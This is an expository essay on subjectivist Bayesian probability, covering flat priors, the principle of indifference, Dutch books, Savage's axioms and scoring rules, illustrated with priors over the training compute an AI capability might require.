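# The subjectivist view that every prior is a belief, and what it asks of AI forecasts

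## Priors, ignorance and the choice of scale

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution a person holds before considering a given body of evidence. Every Bayesian calculation needs one, but scholars have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what a prior means. Some priors spread probability evenly over the possibilities to express ignorance, a practice that *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) traces to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Subjectivists, following the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician L. J. Savage, reject that reading of the even spread. They hold that a prior is always some particular person's belief, so they regard an even spread as an opinion too.

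### Bayes's theorem in one example

*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (Cousins, 2018) works through a case from particle physics. A theorist's model implies that an experiment should record three events on average. If the model is false, the experiment will record none. Even if the model is true, the count will vary from run to run. The chance of recording nothing is then e^−3, or about 0.05, by the Poisson formula, which is standard for counts of rare independent events. The physicists run the experiment and record nothing. How probable is the model now?

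Nobody can say from these figures alone. The 0.05 is the probability of the result given the model, and the question was about the probability of the model given the result. Statisticians call the 0.05 the likelihood of the model: the probability that the observed evidence would have if the model were true. (The likelihood of the model's being false is 1.) The missing figure is the prior, how strongly somebody believed in the model beforehand. Write p for it. Bayes's theorem then gives the posterior, the probability that this person should hold once the result is in:

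P(model true | no events) = 0.05p / (0.05p + 1 × (1 − p))

The numerator is the probability that the model is true and the experiment records nothing. The denominator is the total probability of recording nothing, whether the model is true or false. A physicist who began at 0.5 ends at 0.025/0.525, or about 0.05. One who began at 0.99 ends at about 0.83. Cousins complains that the press, and even some scientists, read a figure like the original 0.05 as the chance that the model is true. That happens to be nearly right for the physicist who began at 0.5, but it is too low by a factor of about seventeen for the one who began at 0.99.

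Suppose the team repeats the experiment and again records nothing. The confident physicist now starts from 0.83, because the posterior from one body of evidence serves as the prior for the next. The second null result lowers her probability to about 0.20. A prior comes before particular evidence but may rest on a great deal of earlier evidence, which is why Cousins objects to calling it "a priori".

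### What a density is

Two probabilities that sum to 1 express a belief about whether a model is true. But many unknown quantities can take any value in a range, and belief about them takes the form of a probability density, which is probability per unit of the quantity. If somebody thinks that a plank is between 0 and 2 metres long and spreads her belief evenly, her density is 0.5 per metre, and the probability of any stretch of the range is its length in metres times 0.5. If the density varies, the probability of a stretch is the area under the density curve over that stretch. Bayes's theorem still applies, and the posterior density is proportional to the likelihood times the prior density.

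She can also describe the plank in centimetres. Her density becomes 0.005 per centimetre, every stretch keeps its probability, and nothing has happened to her beliefs. Other changes of scale do more to the curve. Let x be the old variable and y the new one. A tiny interval dx and the matching interval dy contain the same possibilities, so they must carry the same probability:

p(y) |dy| = p(x) |dx|, and therefore p(y) = p(x) |dx/dy|

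If the graph of y against x is not a straight line, the factor |dx/dy| varies along the range, so a density that is flat in x is not flat in y.

The likelihood needs no such correction, as Cousins stresses. The chance of recording no events is e^−3 whether a physicist describes the model by its expected count, 3, or by the reciprocal of that count, 1/3. The choice of scale therefore does not affect what the evidence contributes. If two analysts with the same data reach different posteriors because one used a prior flat in the count and the other used a prior flat in its reciprocal, the whole difference comes from their priors.

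### The principle of indifference

The rules of probability do not determine where a prior should come from when a person has nothing to go on. The best-known answer is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats it as an additional condition that modern probability theory does not impose. As Norton states the principle in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), if we have "no grounds for preferring one over any other" among several outcomes, we should believe each of them equally. For example, a die has six faces, so each gets a probability of 1/6.

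Assigning equal probabilities is appealing when no reason separates two outcomes, because beliefs ought to rest on reasons and it would be arbitrary to believe one outcome more than the other. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an argument for the case of finitely many outcomes. If someone cannot tell the outcomes apart, shuffling their labels should not change her beliefs, and only equal probabilities stay the same under every shuffle.

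Keynes himself raised a difficulty for the principle of indifference. If a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody has any idea which, indifference gives France a probability of 1/3. But if Ireland and Great Britain are grouped as the British Isles, it gives France 1/2. One natural reply is to ignore the groupings and count the finest possibilities available. That would work for the die, but Norton's University of Pittsburgh teaching text, *HPS 0628 Paradox*, shows that it fails for the unknown colour of a book's cover. The possible colours form a continuous spectrum of wavelengths, from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, which has no finest division.

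### Ten orders of magnitude

Much AI forecasting depends on a continuous quantity of this kind, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Suppose a forecaster is sure that C, the training compute that some AI capability requires, lies between 10^26 and 10^36 operations, but has no view about where in that range. How likely is it that 10^31 operations would be enough?

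If she spreads her probability evenly over C itself, the answer is a simple ratio of lengths:

P(C ≤ 10^31) = (10^31 − 10^26) / (10^36 − 10^26) ≈ 0.00001

That is one chance in a hundred thousand. On this scale, the numbers between 10^35 and 10^36 take up 90 per cent of the range.

She might instead count in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. She then works with the logarithm of C, which runs from 26 to 36, and spreads her probability evenly over that:

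P(C ≤ 10^31) = (31 − 26) / (36 − 26) = 0.5

The range is the same, and so is the ignorance she professes, yet the second answer is fifty thousand times the first.

A prior that is flat on the logarithm goes by the name log-uniform. It is also a density over C, and the rule for changing variables gives its shape. Write L for log₁₀ C. The density of L is 1/10 everywhere between 26 and 36. Since L equals ln C divided by ln 10, its rate of change dL/dC is 1/(C ln 10), and so

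p(C) = p(L) × dL/dC = 1 / (10 × ln 10 × C) ≈ 1 / (23C)

*Log-Uniform Distribution*, a documentation page for the scientific software library SciPy, gives the density at x between limits a and b as 1/(x ln(b/a)), so the density falls as x grows. If C is log-uniform between 10^26 and 10^36, the interval from 10^26 to 10^27 is a billion times narrower than the interval from 10^35 to 10^36, but the density there is a billion times higher, so each interval has a tenth of the probability.

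Other scales are possible too. For example, a forecaster could declare herself indifferent about how many such training runs a fixed stock of computing could complete, a number proportional to 1/C.

| Flat on | P(C ≤ 10^27) | P(C ≤ 10^31) | P(C ≤ 10^35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0000000009 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| log C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1/C | 0.9 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999991 |

Every continuous prior is flat on some scale. To find that scale for any distribution over C, Cousins relabels each value of C with the probability that the distribution assigns to everything below it. The distribution is flat on the new scale by construction. An instruction to use a flat prior therefore rules out nothing unless the scale is specified, and choosing the scale amounts to choosing the prior. Cousins calls the idea of using a flat prior on whatever scale one happens to be using "really really thoughtless"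 and is dismayed by how common it is in his own field.

Good sense cannot always pick out the right scale, though for compute it may well favour the logarithm. Norton emphasises a case from Richard von Mises in which good sense offers no guidance. A glass holds a mixture of water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine lies somewhere between 1/2 and 2. A uniform prior over that ratio gives a 2/3 chance that the glass holds more water than wine, but a uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water, which also lies between 1/2 and 2, gives a 1/3 chance. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns each description into the other, so any reason for favouring one is an equally good reason for favouring the other. A density proportional to 1/x, the log-uniform again, treats the two ratios alike and puts the chance at 1/2. Norton shows, however, that infinitely many other densities also treat them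 alike, so symmetry rules out both uniform priors but does not determine which prior to adopt.

### Three ways to respond

Objective Bayesians hold that evidence, or its absence, fixes or tightly limits which prior is rational, and many of them look for a privileged scale. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys derived one from how the measurement works. Jaynes argued that someone wholly ignorant of a duration t should have the same prior in minutes as in seconds, and only a density proportional to 1/t satisfies this. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel classes Jaynes's answer to a related puzzle about random chords of a circle as what he calls the "well-posing" strategy.

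Norton keeps the principle of indifference but rejects probability as a way to represent complete ignorance. Someone in that state, he argues, believes "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain" all to the same degree. No probability distribution can represent this, because the probability of the third has to be the sum of the probabilities of the first two.

Subjectivists deny that a prior is meant to express ignorance. On their account, the 0.00001 and the 0.5 are two people's opinions about training compute, and the difference between them is no more paradoxical than two racegoers disagreeing about a horse. Subjectivists do ask that a person's probabilities be coherent, which means roughly that no combination of bets she would accept guarantees her a loss. Both forecasters can meet that standard. This reply removes the paradox easily, but a critic may suspect that it also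 makes it hard to say that 0.00001 is a bad forecast and not just a different person's opinion.

The choice of scale matters in practice because several well-known AI forecasts need a distribution over this quantity. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's economic model GATE both took their method for the training requirement from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. *GATE* (2025) has a central estimate of 10^36.5 operations and, following Cotra, allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41, or eight orders of magnitude. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page for Davidson's model, which samples its inputs according to his own beliefs, reports a median requirement of about 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Forecasters still work on a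 logarithmic scale. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) to the AI Futures Model gives most weight to AI's speed-up of coding, partly because that measure seems to grow regularly with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). That is a judgement about a trend rather than a prior over a training requirement, but forecasters who are used to thinking in orders of magnitude will find it natural to be "indifferent" between them too.

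All of these forecasts draw on evidence, and none is simply flat over its range, but where the evidence is thin, the choice of scale can have a large effect on the probability. A government preparing for the year in which some developer can afford 10^31 operations would act very differently on a probability of 0.5 than on one of 0.00001, and the subjectivist would want it to ask whose probability it was acting on.

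## Probability as a person's degree of belief

If every probability is some person's credence, or degree of belief, then something about that person must make it 0.5 rather than 0.3. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey argued that it is what the person is prepared to do. He wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, the year after he died. As Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey began by attacking Keynes, who took probability to be a logical relation between evidence and conclusion that people with good enough intuition could perceive. On Keynes's view, everyone with the same evidence should have the same credence. Ramsey replied that he perceived no such relations, and he suspected that others did not either, because they agreed so little about them. Keynes might have answered that some people have weaker logical intuition than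 others, but that would have been hard to say of Ramsey, who was a respected logician.

Without Keynes's relation, only the person's own belief remains, and Ramsey needed a way to put a number on it. He identified the degree of a belief with, roughly, how far the person is prepared to act on it. He did not use strength of feeling because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Someone who eats a slice of bread without hesitating has no strong feeling that it is free of poison. Ramsey chose betting as the action to measure. He thought it less peculiar than it looks, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

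De Finetti had the same idea in Italy at almost the same time. According to Gillies, he had written out a complete version by April 1928, and he seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937, when he published his best-known paper, "La prévision". According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had anticipated their definition in a 1924 review of Keynes's book.

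### Naming a price

Gillies defines degree of belief through a small experiment. A psychologist wants to know how strongly Mr B believes that an event E will happen. Mr B names a number q, his betting quotient on E. The psychologist then chooses a stake S, and Mr B pays her qS in return for S if E happens. She may also choose a negative S, which makes Mr B the seller of the bet, so he has to name q without knowing whether he will be buying or selling.

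Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to the rule by which one child cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. In their example, John's credence that Donald Trump will win re-election is 0.25, and the bet pays $100 if Trump wins. John would gladly buy the bet for $10. But if he names $10 as his price, his opponent can make him sell at that price. John then receives $10 and has, by his own estimate, a one in four chance of paying out $100, so he expects to lose $15. If he names $40 and has to buy, he also expects to lose $15. He is indifferent between buying and selling only at $25, so naming that price reveals his credence.

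Bets used to measure belief must have small stakes, because a man with only £500 would be foolish to risk all of it on rain tomorrow, however likely he thought it was. Ramsey saw this problem, and also that people do not bother to think about trifling sums, so he measured stakes in utility, a scale of how much a person wants each outcome. De Finetti was content to use money, at least in his early papers. Gillies agrees with him, arguing that nobody has a satisfactory way to put an hour's swimming and an hour's reading on one scale.

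### A sure loss

So far, a bettor could name any numbers. Ramsey and de Finetti's main result is about which sets of numbers she can name without exposing herself to a guaranteed loss.

Suppose again that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and that somebody bets on which it is. In line with Norton's account of complete ignorance, she uses the same betting quotient, 0.4, for "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain". Her opponent sells her a $100 bet on "Ireland" and another on "Great Britain" for $40 each, and buys a $100 bet on "Ireland or Great Britain" from her for $40.

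| | He is from France | He is from Ireland | He is from Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays for two bets | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| She receives for the third | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| She wins | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| She pays out | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Result | −40 | −40 | −40 |

She loses $40 wherever the man comes from, and her opponent didn't need to know anything about him. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 0.4. Let a and b be her betting quotients on two events that cannot both happen, and c her betting quotient on either happening. The winnings cancel as they do in the table, so her result per dollar of stake is c − a − b. If that is negative, she loses. If it is positive, her opponent reverses all three bets and she loses again. She avoids a certain loss only if c = a + b, which is the addition rule for probabilities.

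Similar packages of bets establish the other basic rules, that no probability is negative and that a certain event has probability 1. Ramsey and de Finetti also showed that obeying the rules is enough to avoid a guaranteed loss. If all of a person's prices come from one probability distribution, every package of bets at those prices has an average result of zero under that distribution, whereas a package that loses in every case would have a negative average. Credences with this protection are called coherent.

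Norton could answer that he never meant degrees of ignorance as betting quotients, and the table does not refute him. But a person in the state of ignorance he describes still needs other numbers when she has to act. A more general complaint is that a Dutch book shows that incoherence is imprudent but not that it is mistaken. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that this begs the question against de Finetti, who regarded probabilities as instruments for coping with uncertainty. If that is all they are, an instrument that guarantees a loss is defective. A reader who thinks that credences should above all be accurate will want a different argument, and de Finetti's later work on scoring, described below, comes closer to giving one.

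### Learning from frequencies

If probability is only belief, it is not obvious why seventy heads in a hundred tosses should affect what a person believes about the next toss. De Finetti answered this with the idea of exchangeability, which Ramsey's paper lacked. A series of events is exchangeable for a person if she thinks the probability of a sequence depends only on the number of successes, not their order.

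*Bayesianism* (de Finetti, 1974) gives the example of an urn that starts with one white ball and one black. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The sequences white, white, black (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) and white, black, white (1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4) both have probability 1/12. The draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probability of a sequence. After m white balls in n draws, the probability that the next is white is (m + 1)/(n + 2), so past frequency guides expectation.

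De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series as exchangeable has exactly the same credences as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance and learns about it from the results. This urn, though, has no fixed composition to learn about. De Finetti concluded that the "unknown chance" of the textbooks was a convenient fiction, and that a subjectivist could use the statisticians' formulas without believing in it. Galavotti thinks subjectivism could win over statisticians only after de Finetti had tied belief to frequency in this way.

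### Savage's axioms

The betting argument assumes that people value each additional dollar equally. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, assumed instead that the probabilities in a lottery were known, and used a person's preferences among lotteries to work out how much she wanted each prize. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived both a person's probabilities and her values from her choices.

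In Savage's scheme, a person chooses between acts, and each act leads to a consequence in each possible state of the world. His seven axioms are conditions on the person's preferences. Pawitan and Lee illustrate the second and fourth axioms with a race between horses A, B and C.

1. She can rank any two acts, and if she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, she prefers the first to the third.
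2. Consequences that two acts share make no difference to her choice. If she would rather have $100 on B than $100 on A, she would also rather have a bet that pays on B or C than one that pays on A or C. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. Her preference between two prizes is the same whichever state of the world brings them.
4. The horse she would rather back does not depend on the size of the prize.
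5. She prefers at least one consequence to another.
6. She can divide the possible states so finely that changing what happens in any single piece would not reverse a strict preference.
7. If she prefers every possible consequence of one act to the whole of another act, she prefers the first act. (This matters only when an act can have infinitely many consequences.)

Savage proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if she had a probability distribution over the states and a utility for each consequence, and always took the act with the highest expected utility. She need not be aware of either the probabilities or the utilities. Her probabilities are inferred from her choices between bets with the same prize. If she would rather win the prize if B happens than if A happens, she considers B more probable.

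Savage's theorem shows that if a person's preferences satisfy his seven axioms, exactly one probability distribution fits them. Another person can satisfy the same axioms with different preferences, and so may have a different distribution. The axioms don't include facts about the event, such as how fast the horses in a race are, so the theorem doesn't require the two people to assign the same probabilities.

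Savage did not suppose that people actually behave this way, and at a meeting in 1952 he found that he did not himself. The French economist Maurice Allais was offering people two choices. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Most people take the certain money in the first case and the bigger prize in the second. Write u for the utility of $500,000 and v for that of $2,500,000, with nothing counting as zero. The first preference requires

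u > 0.1v + 0.89u, and therefore 0.11u > 0.1v

while the second requires 0.1v > 0.11u. No utilities satisfy both. Savage had chosen as most people do. He then changed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Savage saw the axioms as standards for correcting oneself, much like logic. Ramsey had moved in a similar direction in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated probability as a matter of consistency. But Pawitan and Lee point out that the sure-thing principle did not determine which choice Savage should change. He would have satisfied it equally well by giving up the certain $500,000.

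### How to measure a belief

Savage offered a simpler definition in a 1959 lecture to a London seminar, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). A person's probability p for an event is the number for which p/(1 − p) equals the highest odds she would offer on it. If she would offer 3 to 1 that it will rain, but no more, her probability of rain is 0.75. Savage recommended this definition because people find it easy to try on themselves.

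De Finetti describes a way to measure a person's credence without using odds. She first finds a hundred cases that she considers equally probable, such as the tickets in a lottery she trusts. She then compares the event in question with groups of tickets. If she thinks the event is more probable than a win for a group of 16 tickets, but less probable than a win for a group of 17, her credence lies between 16 and 17 per cent. The tickets count as equally probable only because she judges them to be.

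Some people refuse to give numbers at all. De Finetti borrows a story from the British statistician Dennis Lindley about a chemical engineer who knew that his process might fail but was reluctant to say how probable failure was. Lindley asked him what he would pay for a device that made the process certain to work. The engineer laughed at $10,000 but took $1,000 more seriously, and after some bargaining the two settled on $750. He also knew what a failure would cost. If it were $15,000, say, his price would correspond to a credence of 750/15,000, or 0.05. (This supposes that he was not paying extra for peace of mind.)

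Bets are an imperfect way to measure a person's degree of belief because they involve an opponent. A bettor who thinks she can guess which side her opponent will take has a reason to quote a price that doesn't match her belief. Berkovitz reports that this worry led de Finetti in his later work to prefer a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Berkovitz also infers from this worry that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure a credence that already existed. If bets defined a person's credence, it would make no sense to worry that she might misreport it in a bet.

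The rule de Finetti favoured is a version of the quadratic or Brier score. Somebody reports a probability q for an event. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If her actual credence is p, then the penalty she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on her report, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence. If her credence is 0.3, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

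Squaring the error removes an incentive to misreport. If the penalty were 1 − q when the event happened and q when it didn't, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), and a person with a credence of 0.3 could lower it from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting zero instead of 0.3. Even the quadratic rule gives people reason to report their actual credence only if they mind each additional unit of penalty equally. Someone who is especially anxious to avoid a large penalty will move her report towards 0.5.

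The quadratic score also penalises incoherence, even without an opponent to exploit it. Suppose somebody reports 0.6 for an event and 0.6 for its not happening. Whatever happens, one report receives a penalty of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If she had reported 0.5 for each, the total would have been 0.50 in either case.

Scores and bets require someone to find out what happened, so de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that can be verified. This causes some trouble for a claim such as "10^31 operations would be enough to train an AI with this capability". A successful training run of that size would confirm the claim, but a failure might only mean that the developers had used the wrong method.

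### Vagueness and dishonesty

None of these methods gives a person precise beliefs if she had none to begin with. In his London lecture Savage admitted that the concept of subjective probability had "serious defects", and he named two, vagueness and a temptation to dishonesty. He compared both to problems in setting a price. A man may find it hard to set odds that a keg of nails meets an industrial standard, or that thick dust covers the moon, but he may find it just as hard to set the lowest price he would accept for his car. The temptation to dishonesty arises once the facts are known. Someone who has just learned what the moon's surface is like can no longer easily say, in good faith, what she would have bet on it. Similarly, a seller who has received a splendid offer finds it hard to say what offer would have been just good enough.

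Savage's defence was that nobody gives up the concept of price because of these difficulties, and that nobody who thinks about economic behaviour could. This is a fair defence of using credences, but it gives less support to quoting them to two decimal places. According to Gillies, de Finetti called exact degrees of belief a fiction that makes the mathematics possible, harmless as long as people remember that the answers are only as precise as the beliefs that went in. Some later Bayesians prefer to represent a vague belief by a range of probabilities. A person can guard against some dishonesty by writing down her probability before the facts come in. In 1971, the year he died, Savage wrote a preface for the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) in which he still called personal probability "a good key, and the best yet known" to the valid uses of probability.

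### Needing no licence

Suppose everyone has agreed on what would settle the claim that 10^31 operations would be enough. One forecaster gives the claim a credence of 0.5 and its denial 0.5. Another, with the same evidence, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Each pair adds up to 1, so no opponent can build a Dutch book against either forecaster. Coherence constrains them further when they assign credences to related claims. If the first forecaster also gives a credence of 0.6 to the claim that 10^30 operations would be enough, she has made a mistake, because whenever 10^30 is enough, 10^31 is too. She can correct this by lowering the 0.6 or raising the 0.5, and coherence does not favour either correction.

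An adherent of the principle of indifference would think that the first forecaster's even split needs a justification, and would find one in the absence of any reason to favour either side. A subjectivist thinks it needs none, because the forecaster has reported how strongly she believes something and her credences are coherent. This is the sense in which indifference "needs no justification". The forecaster at 0.9 needs no justification either, so the first forecaster cannot present her 0.5 as the neutral answer from which the other has departed.

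Many philosophers think that requiring only coherence is far too lenient. Berkovitz quotes Alan Hájek's remark that a theory like de Finetti's permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". For example, a person could be coherent while being almost certain that the moon will turn into cheese next week. Berkovitz answers that Hájek and others have overlooked de Finetti's further requirement that people reach their credences by rigorous reasoning from everything they know. De Finetti denied only that such reasoning would lead everyone to the same number. Berkovitz seems right about de Finetti, but the further requirement does not follow from the betting argument or from Savage's axioms, and a coherent person can ignore it without facing a sure loss.

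De Finetti thought some coherent opinions were better than others. Gillies relates that de Finetti used to have his students write down betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else there.

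## Why a flat prior is an opinion

People who adopt a flat prior seldom think they are stating an opinion. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), Kass and Wasserman noted that most Bayesians by then took de Finetti and Savage as the foundation of their subject, yet most of their analyses used so-called noninformative priors, which come from a formula rather than from anyone's beliefs. De Finetti had attacked the idea behind this practice at a symposium in Berkeley in 1950.

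### Not knowing the temperature

De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, responded to a recent paper by the statistician M. G. Kendall on reconciling the rival theories of probability. Kendall thought that people hardly ever lack all knowledge of the prior probabilities, but that anyone who did lack it could only give every possibility the same probability. De Finetti agreed with the first claim, as long as the probabilities were personal ones, but called the second "a very strange idea".

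De Finetti starts from the view that prior probabilities express a person's own beliefs. A uniform prior then expresses a belief too, which he points out is "just as specific" as the belief in any other fully specified distribution. Someone with no opinion holds no such belief, so we have no reason to attribute the uniform prior to her. He compares her to a person who hasn't heard what the temperature is, and who does not therefore believe that it is zero degrees. It is also unclear what believing that would mean, since zero Celsius is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. Zero seems neutral only because of where someone chose to start the scale.

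Spreading probability evenly commits a person to a good deal, even though it seems like hedging. A defender of flat priors can reasonably object that the comparison with zero is unfair, because betting everything on a single value is reckless, but the objection overlooks that commitment.

### What an even spread commits a person to

Suppose someone believes the temperature is between 0 and 40 degrees Celsius and spreads her belief evenly over that range. She then gives a probability of 1/4 to its being below 10 degrees, so she should regard 3 to 1 as fair odds that it is above 10. She also has a definite probability for every other interval. Someone with no opinion would have no more reason to accept odds of 3 to 1 than any others.

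Flat priors also commit people to particular ways of learning. Sosa and colleagues consider a single trial that can succeed or fail, with an unknown chance θ of success. One statistician puts a flat prior on θ. Another puts a flat prior on the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), a scale that statisticians use routinely and on which a flat prior sometimes passes for noninformative. Let the second statistician restrict the log-odds to the range from −100 to 100, since without some limit her posterior after one trial would have infinite area. Both of them give the first trial a probability of 1/2. Now it succeeds. For each of them, the probability that a second trial will succeed is the average of θ² under her prior divided by the average of θ:

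Flat on θ: (1/3) / (1/2) ≈ 0.67

Flat on the log-odds: 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99

After one success, the second statistician is 99 per cent sure of another. Her prior put nearly all its weight on chances very close to 0 or 1, so a single success convinced her that the chance was close to 1. Such a prior is a strong opinion about how the world works, and it might be sensible for a machine that always does the same thing. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd has learned that the prior didn't express her beliefs. De Finetti recommended this kind of check in his 1974 paper, using an example from Savage and the statistician I. J. Good about a man who claims some extraordinary quality. A person who can't say how probable she finds the claim can ask how many successes in a row would bring her to even odds, and work backwards to her prior probability.

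A person can also end up with an opinion by accident when she combines several flat priors. The astronomy paper *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) gives an example.

 The paper uses a uniform prior for the fraction of planets that have life and another for confounders, which produce a positive result without life. It notes that the implied prior for the number of positive results is then not uniform. A simplified version shows how far from uniform such a result can be. Suppose that a planet tests positive if it has life, with unknown frequency f, or if something else mimics life, with unknown frequency c, and that the two are independent. The frequency of positive results is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − c). With flat priors on f and c, the probability that this exceeds one half is

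1/2 + (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.85

So an astronomer who says she knows nothing about either frequency is 85 per cent confident, before looking at any planets, that most would test positive. The paper calls its priors "diffuse" rather than "non-informative" because every prior informs the posterior to some degree.

### Every continuous distribution is flat on some scale

The Celsius and Fahrenheit example understates the trouble with scales, because a prior that is flat in one is also flat in the other. In 1974 de Finetti warned more broadly that the word "uniform" has no natural meaning, since every continuous prior is flat on some scale.

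The proof is short, and it uses the relabelling that Cousins described. Let F(c) be the probability that a person gives to C being at most c. Assume that F rises continuously from 0 to 1 over the range she considers possible, with no level stretches. Define a new quantity U = F(C), which relabels each value of C with the probability of everything up to it. Take any number u between 0 and 1, and let c be the value at which F(c) = u. Then U is at most u exactly when C is at most c, and so

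P(U ≤ u) = P(C ≤ c) = F(c) = u

If the probability that a quantity is at most u equals u for every u between 0 and 1, the quantity is uniformly distributed on that range. Her belief is therefore flat on the scale U, whatever its shape on the scale C.

The proof applies only to continuous distributions. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that no amount of computing would be enough, her distribution has a lump that no change of scale can spread out. The result covers every prior about training compute that has no such lump.

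Take a sceptic who agrees that the requirement lies between 10^26 and 10^36 operations but thinks the higher orders of magnitude more likely. Write x for log₁₀ C, and let her density rise in a straight line from zero at x = 26:

p(x) = (x − 26) / 50, and therefore F(x) = ((x − 26) / 10)²

The sceptic's probability that 10^31 operations would be enough is (5/10)², or 0.25, half that of the forecaster who is flat on the logarithm. But she can also call herself indifferent, because her prior is flat on the scale ((x − 26)/10)². Equal steps on that scale divide her range into four equally probable parts, at about 10^31, 10^33.1 and 10^34.7 operations. If flatness justified a prior, it would justify her 0.25 just as well as the other forecaster's 0.5.

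The log-uniform forecaster will rightly object that the sceptic's scale is contrived, because it was built from the sceptic's opinion. The theorem does not imply that all scales are equally sensible. But once she argues that the logarithm is a better scale for computing requirements, she is giving reasons about computing, and her prior has to rest on those reasons rather than on being flat.

She might look for a measure of spread that does not depend on the scale. For a finite list of possibilities, a well-known candidate is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is greatest when all the probabilities are equal. Jaynes proposed choosing the prior with the greatest entropy among those that fit what a person knows. But over a continuous range, she has to measure entropy relative to some base density, and without further constraints the prior with the greatest entropy is that base density. Kass and Wasserman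 consider choosing the base almost as hard as choosing a prior, which makes the method "rather circular".

The same problem arises when the possibilities are finite, since equal probabilities depend on how somebody groups the possibilities, as with France and the British Isles. Kass and Wasserman think this causes scientists little trouble in practice, because scientists use their judgement to choose a sensible level of detail. A subjectivist can agree, since the probability then depends on the scientists' judgement.

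### Reasons for preferring a scale

The paradoxes of indifference are therefore not a problem for anyone who never derived probabilities from ignorance. In the water and wine example, someone who has a distribution for the ratio of water to wine can calculate what it implies for the ratio of wine to water. The two distributions express the same opinion, and they cannot both be uniform. A contradiction arises only if she also accepts a rule that her ignorance entitles her to a uniform distribution on each ratio, and subjectivists never accepted that rule.

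That is an advantage, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 0.25 and 0.5, and objective Bayesians complain that it leaves the choice arbitrary. Evidence can still help her choose a scale. De Finetti insisted that a person should take account of symmetries, frequencies and analogies from all her experience. If a forecaster had records of how much computing fifty comparable capabilities had needed, and about equal numbers fell within each factor of ten, she would have good reason to make her prior for the fifty-first flat over the logarithm of computing.

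Symmetry can give a reason even without such records. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) sets out the best-known case, Jeffreys's argument about a distance or any other positive quantity r whose unit is arbitrary. Like Jaynes's argument about minutes and seconds, it leads to a density proportional to 1/r, which is again the log-uniform.

*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* also notes that a prior uniform over all positive numbers conflicts with beliefs that people hold strongly, and that few accept it.

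De Finetti knew of arguments like this in 1951. A writer named Dumas had derived priors from invariance, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had arrived at equal probabilities from the structure of sentences. De Finetti found this work very interesting and accepted that it might reasonably lead someone to adopt those priors. He denied only that the person would then be reporting an absence of opinion. This seems right, because the argument for 1/r rests on the premise that no size of r is special, and whether a person should accept that premise depends on what r is. Hardly anyone would accept it for the height of an adult. Someone who accepts it for an unknown distance is making a judgement about that distance, which other people can examine and dispute.

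### Savage on knowing nothing

In the London discussion that Savage and colleagues published in 1962, Savage also said that people who are vague about a quantity are tempted to say they know nothing about it, but that nobody had managed to give a "satisfactory definition" of that expression. (Kass and Wasserman misquote him as saying "precise". The difference matters a little, because precise definitions are easy to produce, such as "flat on C" or "flat on log C".) He thought the expression was usually untrue, too. Someone who cannot state a probability distribution for the weight of a potato in her hand still knows roughly how much postage it would need.

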